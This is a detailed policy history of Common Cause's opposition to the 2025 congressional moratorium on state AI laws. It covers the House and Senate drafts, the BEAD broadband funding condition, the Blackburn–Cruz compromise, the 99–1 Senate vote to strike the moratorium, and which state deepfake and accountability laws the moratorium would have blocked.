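# Common Cause and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

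## What is Common Cause, and what did Congress propose in 2025?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July. Preemption is the legal term for federal law displacing state law, and the argument over whether Congress should preempt state AI laws has continued since. Common Cause, a membership organisation better known for its work on voting and campaign money, opposed the 2025 clause and similar attempts since.

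### Common Cause and its California project

John Gardner, a Republican who had served in President Lyndon Johnson's cabinet, founded Common Cause in 1970 as "a people's lobby". It now counts a combined 1.5 million "members and supporters" and has a headquarters in Washington and offices in more than 25 states. *Our Impact*, Common Cause's timeline of campaigns it takes credit for, is mostly about how democracy works: the voting age of 18, the 1974 law that created the Federal Election Commission (FEC), limits on campaign donations, fairer electoral districts, and the 15,000 volunteers it recruited to help voters at polling places in 2024. Common Cause is not connected to Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, or to the news site Common Dreams.

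Common Cause's interest in AI grew out of its election work, specifically on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that show real people saying or doing things they never did. In October 2023, Common Cause and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, asked the FEC to extend its rule against "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deliberately false AI content in campaign advertising. The consumer group Public Citizen had filed the original petition. Common Cause's *FEC Urged to Amend Regulation to Account for False AI Content* cited examples from the Chicago mayoral race and the Republican primary, and noted that states were already acting on their own. The organisation's campaign page on AI still describes the technology mainly as a way to "super-charge election disinformation".

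The California chapter went further. On Election Day 2023, eighteen months before the moratorium, it launched the California Institute for Technology and Democracy, now the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). In California Common Cause's *Groundbreaking New Institute Launched to Combat Dangers of AI & Disinformation* (2023), the chapter's executive director, Jonathan Mehta Stein, justified the launch by arguing that Congress had not shown it was capable of meaningful reform and that states like California had to fill the gap. CITED is part of the chapter, and CalMatters, a news organisation that keeps a database of state legislative testimony, lists it as a California Common Cause project. CITED continued to work on state bills into 2026.

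In California an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which means that it promotes (and often helps to write) a measure that a legislator introduces. CITED sponsored four in 2024, which California Common Cause's *Bills to Address AI’s Threats to Elections Clear First Hurdles* describes as they stood that spring:

- AB 3211 would have required AI companies to embed data in generated content that identifies it as such, and social media platforms to label it.
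- AB 2655 required platforms to label election deepfakes and, in the most egregious cases close to an election, to ban them.
- AB 2839 banned deepfakes that deceive voters about candidates or election officials in mailers, robocalls and television ads.
- SB 1228 would have made platforms mark heavily followed or very active accounts as "identity unverified" if their owners gave no basic identity information.

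On 17 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two election deepfake bills from CITED's package, AB 2655 and AB 2839, and a third from outside it. Both CITED laws were still on the books while Congress was debating the moratorium, but federal judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 in early August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that he struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds on 29 August. California appealed in September.

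### Preemption with nothing to replace the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also state explicitly in a statute that it displaces state law, which is called express preemption. The Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) lists broadcasting, aviation, copyright, product labelling and medical device safety as fields where Congress has done this. The Center argues that in each field, Congress replaced the state rules it removed with federal ones.

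The moratorium would have suspended the states' AI rules for its duration without any federal rules to replace them. Congress had recently passed the Take It Down Act, on sharing intimate images without the subject's consent, but very little else about AI.

The Brennan Center's history is perhaps slightly oversimplified. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by lawyers for one of the plaintiffs, AB 2655 was preempted by an older federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 displaces state law mainly by shielding internet platforms from liability for what their users post, and it places few duties on them. But Congress had still decided who would be liable for what. In 2025, it proposed to bar states from regulating AI while setting no AI rules of its own.

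There are reasonable arguments for preemption in general, and some critics of the moratorium accepted them. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) granted that a single national regime could spare small firms the cost of complying with many different state laws, but objected that the proposals removed state protections without a national framework to replace them. The Brennan Center put the number of state laws involved at more than 149 since 2019, while The Markup cited Stanford researchers who found 131 since 2016.

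### The House text

The moratorium first appeared on 11 May 2025, in a draft from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The draft would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, moved to strike the moratorium and lost by 29 votes to 24. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill, H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 to 214.

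By then the wording was longer. Section 43201(c), which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, would have barred any state or "political subdivision" (a county or city, for instance) from enforcing a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" the three kinds of technology where they had "entered into interstate commerce". Legislatures could still have passed AI laws of this kind, but the laws would have had no force until 2035.

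The definitions were broad. An AI system was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any program built on AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modelling that produces a simple result, such as a score or a recommendation, and replaces or materially influences a human decision. Statistical modelling long predates what most people now call AI, and an ordinary credit score would seem to qualify. Haykel thought the definitions could also cover the algorithms that social media companies use to rank posts.

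Under the exceptions, states could still enforce laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to clear legal obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption. They could not enforce substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on its design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability, unless the requirements came from federal law or from a generally applicable law, one that covers conduct regardless of how people do it. Even a generally applicable law had to treat AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. Any fee or bond had to be reasonable and tied to cost.

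The House text joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. A general anti-discrimination statute would fail the first condition, even if it treated AI and other tools equally, because its primary purpose is not to promote AI. Most commentators, including Haykel, read the generally applicable laws as a separate exception, which is presumably what the drafters meant. But a company fighting a state in court would have had good reason to prefer the literal reading.

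A separate exception would have let states enforce any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". A state could have kept prosecuting people for a deepfake it had made a crime, but the exception would not have covered a ban enforced only through civil fines or private lawsuits. It also would not have covered AB 2655, which worked through court orders and, as Common Cause explains, created no criminal or civil liability.

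### Broadband money and the Byrd rule

H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, too few for the 60 votes that most contested legislation needs. Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that have no budget effect or whose budget effect is merely incidental to a policy aim. Any senator can raise a point of order against such a provision, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, and overturning that ruling takes 60 votes. Simply ordering states to stop enforcing their laws does not obviously spend or save federal money.

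Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to solve this on 5 June by attaching the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) gives the full text. His proposal added $500 million to BEAD and allowed states to spend program money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. To receive BEAD funds, states had to comply with the moratorium and certify that they did. The Commerce Department could "deobligate" (cancel) grants already awarded to a state that broke the terms.

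The moratorium paragraph, however, still contained a flat ban that did not mention whether a state had taken any money. The exception for criminal penalties disappeared, and the one for generally applicable laws became looser. It no longer required equal treatment of AI and comparable systems, and it now named "a body of common law" (judge-made law such as negligence) as an example.

On 21 June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), from the law firm Covington, called her conclusion a surprise. Four days later the Commerce Committee published new text that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it to states that had BEAD money obligated to them after the bill became law. Cruz described the pause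 as a voluntary condition on only the new $500 million.

The bill's wording was hard to reconcile with that description. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, pointed out in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that the condition covered money available under "this section", which meant the statute behind the entire program. The government had committed most of the original $42.45 billion to the states but had not yet released it. The Center worried that the Commerce Department could withhold all of that money from a state until it accepted the condition.

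MacDonough seems to have seen a problem as well. On 26 June Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told reporters that the parliamentarian had asked Cruz to rewrite the provision. Cantwell was a leading opponent, so her account was not neutral, but the Brennan Center reported the next day that MacDonough had ruled that the provision could pass by simple majority only if it affected nothing beyond the $500 million. A new draft followed on 27 June. The Center for American Progress thought it fixed nearly all of the problem but had some doubt about one phrase on appropriations.

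This was a large change in legal effect. Divided evenly among fifty states, the original program comes to about $850 million a state and the new money to about $10 million, though BEAD does not actually divide its funds evenly. A state could much more easily afford to turn down the new money and keep its AI laws.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, still objected. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn wanted to preserve it, along with laws on child sexual abuse material. On Sunday 29 June the two senators announced a compromise. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and would still apply to states that wanted part of the $500 million. The list of exempt laws now included those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image,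 voice or likeness.

But these laws were exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published that same night for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the new wording probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI systems and their output, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, which makes it a clear case of a disproportionate burden.

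Their reading rests partly on a comma before the burden test, which they argued made the test apply to every item on the list and not just to the last one, common law. Cantwell's office circulated the passage without that comma. Their other argument, which seems stronger, is that common law is general by nature and unlikely to single out AI, so the test would have had little effect if it applied to common law alone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the friendlier view in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, where it counted the named categories as real concessions to Blackburn.

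The uncertainty would have mattered even if R Street was right. Arnold and Bullock expected the moratorium to be privately enforceable, meaning any company facing enforcement of a state AI law could have sued to block it. A judge would then have had to decide, law by law, how much burden was too much. Cantwell also disputed that the money was optional. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, her office argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted both the new funds and the pause.

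### The vote of 1 July

The compromise lasted about a day. Blackburn's office confirmed to Axios (2025) that it was off, and by the end of 30 June Blackburn was leading an amendment to remove the provision. In *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), EPIC, a privacy group that had opposed the ban, names the sponsors as Blackburn, Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had filed a similar amendment earlier that day.

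The Senate voted on Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, during an all-night session. The Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025) records the result at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July as 99 to 1 in favour. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

Accounts differ on the length of the moratorium the senators struck. The Markup says the Senate had already cut it to five years, while EPIC and the Commerce Committee's Democrats describe a ten-year moratorium. The longer figure is probably right, since Blackburn had abandoned the five-year deal before the vote. Either way, the amendment removed the whole section on support for AI, including the $500 million. Shortly after noon, the Senate passed the rest of H.R. 1 by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie and Tillis again voting no. The bill went back to the House and became law without a moratorium, so states could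 keep enforcing their AI laws.

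## What did Common Cause do against the moratorium, and how much did it count?

Common Cause asked its members to write to the Senate, and its California project, CITED, signed two large coalition letters that the national organisation did not sign. Common Cause later claimed a share of the victory, but there is little evidence of how many members wrote or whether any senator took notice.

### The email to members

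In June 2025 Common Cause emailed its supporters, asking them to "tell the Senate to REJECT Trump's budget bill". The text survives as a repost on a private blog. It is probably genuine, because a later petition on Common Cause's website against adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill repeats the line "States have stepped up where Congress has failed" and ends in nearly the same words.

The email called the budget bill a "blank check for Big Tech". It argued that Congress had failed to regulate AI, so states had done it instead, with support from both parties and sometimes unanimously. It said that more than 20 states protected voters from deceptive AI in elections, and that others banned AI-based discrimination in health care and employment. It warned that the House bill would erase all these protections and keep states from acting for ten years, when AI was already denying people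 jobs, spreading lies and exposing their private lives to companies. The email linked to three online articles as evidence, including one from Tech Policy Press on the state laws.

It also attacked the bill's cuts to Medicaid, food assistance, education and housing, and wanted senators to reject the whole bill, not just the clause on AI. The campaign failed by that standard, since the Senate removed the moratorium and passed the rest of the bill a few hours later.

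Common Cause later described the request more narrowly. Its 22 August article, *By Defeating the Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), mentions a "letter writing campaign" in which members could urge the Senate to strike the provision. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the form letter linked in the email may have asked for less than the email did. The article puts the result under the heading "The Pressure Worked" but gives no count of the letters and names no senator who responded to them. An item on Common Cause's website, apparently from July, has the headline "Your Advocacy Just Stopped a Dangerous AI Giveaway".

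The email blamed "Trump and his Big Tech cronies", a tone that would not have helped with Republicans, whose votes were the ones in doubt. But organisations write emails like this to get their own members to act, and a senator's staff would have seen only the resulting letters.

### The coalition letters

At least six large coalition letters went to Congress between 19 May and 30 June. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised two. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), Common Cause's partner in the 2023 request to the FEC, organised one. The other three came from a coalition concerned mainly with children, led by Common Sense Media (2025) and Encode AI (2025), an AI policy group.

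| Date | Lead organisation | Signers | CITED signed? | Common Cause signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress | More than 140 | Yes | No |
| 21 May | Common Sense Media and partners | 77 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12 June | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | 60 | No | No |
| 25 June | Demand Progress | More than 140 | Yes | No |
| 27 June | Encode AI and partners | More than 140 | No | No |
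| 30 June | Common Sense Media and partners | More than 130 | No | No |

The announcement of the 21 May letter names only the four groups that led it, so Common Cause could have been among the rest.

Demand Progress's first letter, to the House, called the moratorium a "total immunity provision". The letter argued that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and not be held accountable. That was an overstatement, because the House text had exceptions for criminal penalties and (on most readings) for generally applicable laws. On the second exception, the letter argued that regulators often need AI-specific disclosure rules to find out how a system works, and that without this information they would struggle to enforce even ordinary negligence or discrimination law. It also responded to the case for deregulation, arguing that people adopt a new technology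 faster when they have reason to trust it.

The second letter, to the Senate, repeated most of the first. It added an attack on the link to BEAD, the federal broadband fund, calling that link "budgetary blackmail" (Demand Progress, 2025). In the accompanying announcement, *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*, Demand Progress argued that the link had made the ban worse. That is debatable, because a state could in principle escape a funding condition by turning down the money, and the House text offered no such escape. But that week's draft possibly put a state's entire BEAD grant at stake.

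The Leadership Conference wrote to senators about civil rights. It warned that the moratorium could stop Colorado, Washington and Virginia from enforcing their laws requiring independent tests or accuracy standards for facial recognition. It noted that six of the seven people then known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. It also mentioned laws in Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico on disclosing AI in political advertisements, the part of the letter closest to Common Cause's own work. It urged senators to delete the moratorium entirely because it "cannot be saved through edits".

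Common Sense Media's coalition focused on children. In its May letter, it warned that states would be unable to act on sexualised AI companions or on the algorithms that recommend posts to teenagers. By late June the coalition was also arguing about broadband. Encode AI thought that a state accepting any of the new $500 million would still put its existing BEAD money at risk, even after the rewrite the parliamentarian had requested. The Center for American Progress was less pessimistic.

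The last letter, on 30 June, responded to the Blackburn–Cruz compromise and objected to its burden test on the same grounds as Arnold and Bullock. It also argued that, with only $500 million to divide among the states, many would decline the money and keep their laws. Companies would then still face different rules in different states, which should have worried the moratorium's supporters too.

The opposition was smaller than six letters suggest, because many groups signed more than one. Demand Progress's two lists of signers are nearly identical (the second adds the Center for American Progress Action Fund and the Tech Oversight Project), and many of the child safety groups signed both of the late June letters. Still, the two coalitions differed in politics as well as subject. Demand Progress had unions, arts organisations and environmental groups, while the children's coalition included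 social conservatives such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council. Republican senators would presumably have found the children's coalition harder to dismiss.

### Where Common Cause's name is missing

Common Cause was represented on the Demand Progress letters through CITED. Perhaps the national office thought CITED's signature was enough. It does sign such letters in its own name, as it did in 2024 when it joined a Public Citizen letter asking the Senate to approve bills on election deepfakes.

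Common Cause did not sign the Leadership Conference letter, though the letterhead lists it among the 31 organisations on the board of directors. Eleven other board members signed separately, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The remaining 19, including the League of Women Voters, did not, so the absence of Common Cause's signature does not suggest that it disagreed with the letter.

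Other election groups also seem to have acted separately, without a joint letter of their own. Before the House vote, Campaign Legal Center's president, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, objected to the moratorium in *CLC's Trevor Potter Urges Congress to Reject Problematic Provisions in Budget Reconciliation*. The Brennan Center signed both Demand Progress letters and published its own analysis. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, signed the letters of 27 and 30 June and later mentioned candidates' need for protection from deepfakes when it welcomed the Senate vote. Judging by the signed letters, the Brennan Center and Issue One both did more in the coalitions than the national Common Cause.

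### State officials and petitions

State elected officials had a more direct interest, since the moratorium would have taken power from them. In May, forty attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. The leading signatories included Phil Weiser of Colorado, a Democrat, and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

State legislators followed in June with a letter to Congress. The Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* counts 260 signatures, from 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Advocacy groups helped to organise the letter, though Common Cause is not one of those named. Their help makes it difficult to separate the influence of campaigners from that of officials, since the signatures had to be collected from all fifty states in a few weeks.

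Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to the Senate, asking it to "let states function as the laboratories of democracy". Venzke (2025), in a letter for the ACLU, lists their states, which include Tennessee. All of them except Georgia had two Republican senators, which makes 32 of the party's 53. It is considerably more awkward for a senator to tell a governor of their own party that Washington should stop the state from enforcing its laws than to ignore a letter from Greenpeace.

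The petitions were smaller than the coalitions' size might suggest. Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025) reported more than 25,000 signatures on 4 June for a petition run by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. By 17 June, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* put the total at over 60,000. After the vote, Demand Progress claimed that more than 100,000 people had warned Congress. These figures probably overlap, so they can't simply be added together, and none includes a separate count of Common Cause's members.

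### Why the Blackburn–Cruz deal collapsed

Blackburn opposed the moratorium before she negotiated over it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* describes a June press conference where she appeared with Cantwell and Skrmetti, her own state's attorney general. On 28 June she shared the children's coalition letter and wrote of its signers, "We must stand with them." The next day she announced the compromise with Cruz.

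Those same groups rejected it within hours. On 30 June Common Sense Media (2025) said that the two senators had developed the text "without our input" and that it would roll back protections for children. Public Citizen wrote in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), "This new language fixes nothing." Consumer Federation of America argued in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) that the burden test made the provision worse than before. Blackburn abandoned the deal by the end of the day.

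This is the best evidence that advocacy groups affected the outcome. Blackburn needed to be able to say that the compromise protected children and musicians, and the organisations best placed to confirm this were publicly denying it. Her stated reason for withdrawing is consistent with this. Project Liberty, a technology reform group that had signed the 27 June letter, quotes her explanation in its newsletter *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws*. She said, in essence, that Congress should not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online. Her position left room for preemption later, on better terms.

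But the timing does not prove that the groups changed Blackburn's mind. Tennessee's governor and attorney general opposed the moratorium, the state's music industry had an obvious interest in the ELVIS Act, and Cantwell, a Democrat, was also attacking the compromise. Any of these might have been enough to change her mind. Blackburn had also agreed with the groups two days earlier, so at most they made it harder for her to accept the compromise.

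### How much did the campaign matter?

The 99–1 vote overstates how many senators anyone persuaded. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. If every Democrat opposed the provision, four Republican votes were enough to strike it, and Blackburn and Collins had already supplied two. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) traces the vote to opposition from "a handful of Republicans", who objected over deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Once they had made defeat likely, other Republicans had little reason to vote for a provision their governors disliked.

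The moratorium might therefore have failed even if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Collins and others would still have objected, though perhaps too few of them to defeat it. Project Liberty thought the ban had gone from likely to dead "in the span of a few days". Advocates described a longer build-up, and Demand Progress (2025) wrote in an August letter to the Senate's Democratic leader that the vote "did not come out of nowhere". Both accounts have some truth. Six weeks of objections from states and campaigners had made the moratorium unpopular, but Cruz still seemed to have a workable compromise on the evening of 29 June.

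Most explanations of the vote come from people who took part in the fight and had reason to want credit, though not all of them credit themselves. The Tech Oversight Project's *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium* praised Blackburn, Cantwell and Edward Markey for "aggressively whipping" (rounding up votes from) their colleagues. Public Citizen pointed to conservative governors, child safety experts and more than 130 advocacy groups.

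Advocacy groups can reasonably claim to have supplied senators with arguments and made it politically riskier to vote for the moratorium. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee quoted the Demand Progress letter in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, attributing it to "Civil Society (140 organizations)". The ACLU told senators that it would count the vote in its ratings of them. Demand Progress, Encode AI and the Tech Oversight Project ran a campaign to track votes and mobilise constituents.

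It is much harder to credit Common Cause in particular. CITED was one of about 140 names on the letter, which would have read the same without it. Common Cause's members could have sent many letters of their own. If one in a hundred of its 1.5 million members and supporters had written, that would have been 15,000 letters, more than half the number of signatures on the petition of 4 June. But the number could equally have been a few hundred, and most of the letters may have gone to Democrats who already opposed the moratorium. In its August article, Common Cause attributes the vote to "people speaking out across the country", but the PBS story it links to for the result has "complaints from states" in its URL. Given who the decisive senators were, PBS's explanation seems closer to the truth.

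## Was Common Cause right that state deepfake and accountability laws were at risk?

Common Cause was right to worry about state accountability laws, because the moratorium would very probably have stopped Colorado, Illinois and other states from enforcing theirs. Common Cause had a weaker case on election deepfake laws, since lawyers were unsure whether the moratorium covered them. Federal judges have since ruled against several of those laws for other reasons.

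The argument in the June email, which Common Cause's allies also made, has four steps:

1. Congress has not regulated AI.
2. States have, often with votes from both parties.
3. The moratorium would have wiped out the state laws and put nothing in their place.
4. Voters and consumers would therefore have lost protection.

### What Congress and the states had done

The claim about Congress is largely true. Branch and Beller (2025), in *Buried in Congress’s Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight*, point out that the Senate had held forums on AI and the House had commissioned a task force, but neither had produced much. The Kids Online Safety Act had overwhelming support in the Senate but never got a vote in the House. The exception was the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the victim asks. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium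 could stall their progress* (2025) notes that the Act does not let victims sue, though some state laws do.

Congress has still done nothing about AI in elections. In September 2026, Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* advised campaigns on how to manage without any federal rules on AI.

The claim about the states is also sound, particularly for deepfakes. Branch and Beller, both of Public Citizen, write that many states passed their deepfake laws unanimously. In 2026 Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people, according to *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

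Accountability laws were more contentious. Politicians in both parties voted for some of them but also had doubts about them. As Brookings recounts, Virginia's Republican governor vetoed a bill on algorithmic discrimination because he thought it would dampen innovation, and Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a California bill on the most advanced models. A Republican legislator in Texas narrowed his own bill to deal mainly with government agencies.

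### How many election deepfake laws were there?

Common Cause's figure of more than 20 states was, if anything, low. The Brennan Center counted 25 in late June 2025, although it used a slightly wider category that included any law on the use of AI in campaigns and elections. In May, Branch and Beller had put the number at half the states. Most of these laws were new, since at least 16 states passed such bills in 2024 alone.

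State deepfake laws differ in what they require and how they are enforced. Wisconsin requires a disclosure on paid political audio or video that contains synthetic media, and enforces it through civil liability. Minnesota bans deepfakes meant to influence an election during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during the voting period, and prosecutors can bring charges. California's AB 2839 let anyone who received deceptive election content sue for damages, while AB 2655 put the duties on platforms.

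It is harder to give a number for late 2026. California, Hawaii and Montana have all lost federal court cases over their laws since the Senate vote, but a law can stay on the books after a judge bars the state from enforcing it. A state may also have more than one such law. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) pointed out that California had a separate rule requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their ads, which that case did not affect.

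### Which laws would the moratorium have blocked?

Common Cause was right that the moratorium included no replacement for the state laws, but whether it would have eliminated them varies from law to law.

Haykel examined 16 state laws and rated how likely the moratorium was to void each one. He rated six "likely", eight "possible" and two "unlikely". He wrote for a group that opposed the moratorium and picked the laws as illustrations, so the proportions mean little, but the differences between types of law are more useful. All six "likely" laws were accountability laws, such as Illinois' rule that employers must tell job applicants when AI will evaluate their video interviews. The three laws in his sample on deepfakes and voice imitation were all rated only "possible".

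The two "unlikely" laws restrict how state agencies in California and New Hampshire use AI. Haykel thought that use had no connection to interstate commerce. By the same reasoning, Kentucky could probably have kept its rules on AI decisions by state government. Branch and Beller had listed those rules as at risk, but they were writing about the committee's earlier draft.

It was unclear whether the moratorium covered deepfake laws, because it applied to laws "regulating" AI models and systems, and a deepfake law mostly regulates what people publish. The Brennan Center estimated that more than 149 laws could become unenforceable, but it was also unsure whether the moratorium would reach laws on the users of AI. It had found that most of the key state laws deal with abuse by users, not with how companies design AI, and concluded that a moratorium would bring companies little relief. That seems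 right, but if a court had read the moratorium as protecting only developers, most of the 149 laws would have survived.

Three examples show how much depended on the drafting. The last column assumes the state had accepted some of the $500 million and the pause that came with it.

| Law | House text | Blackburn–Cruz text |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI in political ads, with civil enforcement (California AB 2355) | Blocked, if a court decided that it regulated AI and not just AI's output | Same doubt, plus the burden test |
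| Deepfake ban with criminal penalties (Minnesota) | Prosecutions could continue | Perhaps exempt as a law on likeness, but would probably fail the burden test |
| Colorado AI Act | Blocked | Blocked |

AB 2355 was the third election bill that Newsom signed in September 2024. None of the House text's exceptions fits the law well, because it singles out AI, does nothing to promote AI and relies on civil enforcement. Its survival would have depended on how courts read the word "regulating". Haykel said of the similar Wisconsin law that a disclosure duty could count as regulating AI, but a court might distinguish between AI systems and the material they produce.

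Under the Blackburn–Cruz text, California could also have argued that AB 2355 was a law against deceptive practices. The law would then have had to pass the burden test. Its labeling requirement is a light burden but applies only to AI-made ads, and whether it passed the test could have been litigated for years.

Haykel thought that under the House text, Virginia could have kept prosecuting people who use synthetic content for fraud or defamation, but that the moratorium might have voided the victim's right to sue over the same content. This would have given states that wanted to keep their deepfake laws a reason to add criminal penalties.

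The Senate had dropped the criminal exception, so under the compromise Minnesota would have had to argue that its deepfake ban protected candidates' voices and likenesses. Arnold and Bullock's doubts about the ELVIS Act would apply to that law too, though R Street would presumably have been more hopeful.

Colorado's AI Act was much more clearly at risk. It covers "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses that use these systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the Act also requires impact assessments and risk management policies. The moratorium named these kinds of duty. Under the compromise, Colorado might have called the Act a law on unfair practices, but a law written only for AI would have had great difficulty passing the burden test.

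CITED's own laws might have had a better chance of surviving preemption than any of these. AB 2839 covered media that someone had "intentionally digitally created or modified", according to the ruling in HLLI's case against it. That wording includes photos and videos edited without AI, so California could have argued that the law was generally applicable and treated AI like any other tool. AB 2655 used nearly the same definition.

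### How much protection would people have lost?

States would still have had their older laws. Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group that wanted the Senate to adopt the House text, stressed that the moratorium preserved "technology-neutral" consumer protection and civil rights laws. Such laws do apply to AI. Brookings describes how New Jersey's attorney general had issued guidance applying the state's discrimination law to automated decisions, and how Texas had settled with a health care AI company accused of deceptive claims.

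But these laws often depend on the victim knowing what happened. In 2024 Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that discriminates, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for race and other protected traits. Employers must also notify workers when they use AI in employment decisions. Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void the amendment. Illinois could presumably have kept enforcing the rest of the Act, but an applicant who never learns that a program scored them is unlikely to complain. The email therefore overstated the loss when it warned that the bill would erase all these protections, but the loss would have been real. Some of the protections were also not yet in force, since the Colorado AI Act was not due to take effect until February 2026.

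It is less clear what voters would have lost. Brookings acknowledged uncertainty about how much deepfakes had affected the 2024 election. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that opponents of AB 2655 went further, arguing that California had not shown that the content it targeted had ever deceived a single voter. That criticism is fair, but it would be hard to prove what changed a voter's mind, and a weak effect in 2024 is little evidence of what deepfakes would do under a moratorium lasting until 2035.

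### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Supporters of the moratorium worried that companies would face a "patchwork" of different and possibly conflicting rules in every state. Alliance for the Future noted that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in state legislatures and wanted to give Congress "breathing room" to write national standards.

Fung (2025) argued more carefully for a pause in *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. He thought ten years was too long and a budget bill was the wrong place for the policy, so he proposed a three-year pause passed as ordinary legislation. He based his argument on privacy, where dozens of states passed their own laws while Congress stalled. In his view, this raised costs for businesses, left people in other states unprotected, and made it harder for Congress to agree on federal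 bills in 2022 and 2024, because legislators wanted to defend their own state's approach.

If he is right, Congress has failed partly because states acted, which is awkward for Common Cause. But the history only partly supports him. *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, a December 2025 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the United States has been working on comprehensive privacy legislation for more than 20 years. Congress had already failed for more than a decade when California passed its privacy law in 2018. A three-year pause might well have ended with no federal law and strong pressure to extend the pause.

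Critics of the patchwork argument usually replied that it relied on counts of bills, not laws. Winters (2025), in *Senators, Vote to Remove this Dangerous AI Moratorium*, wrote for the Consumer Federation of America that "very few have passed", and that many of those were procedural or even favourable to AI. This is true as a proportion. States considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed nearly 100, or about one in seven, and in 2025 they signed more than 100 out of more than 1,000. But about 200 laws in two years is still a lot, and the total was growing.

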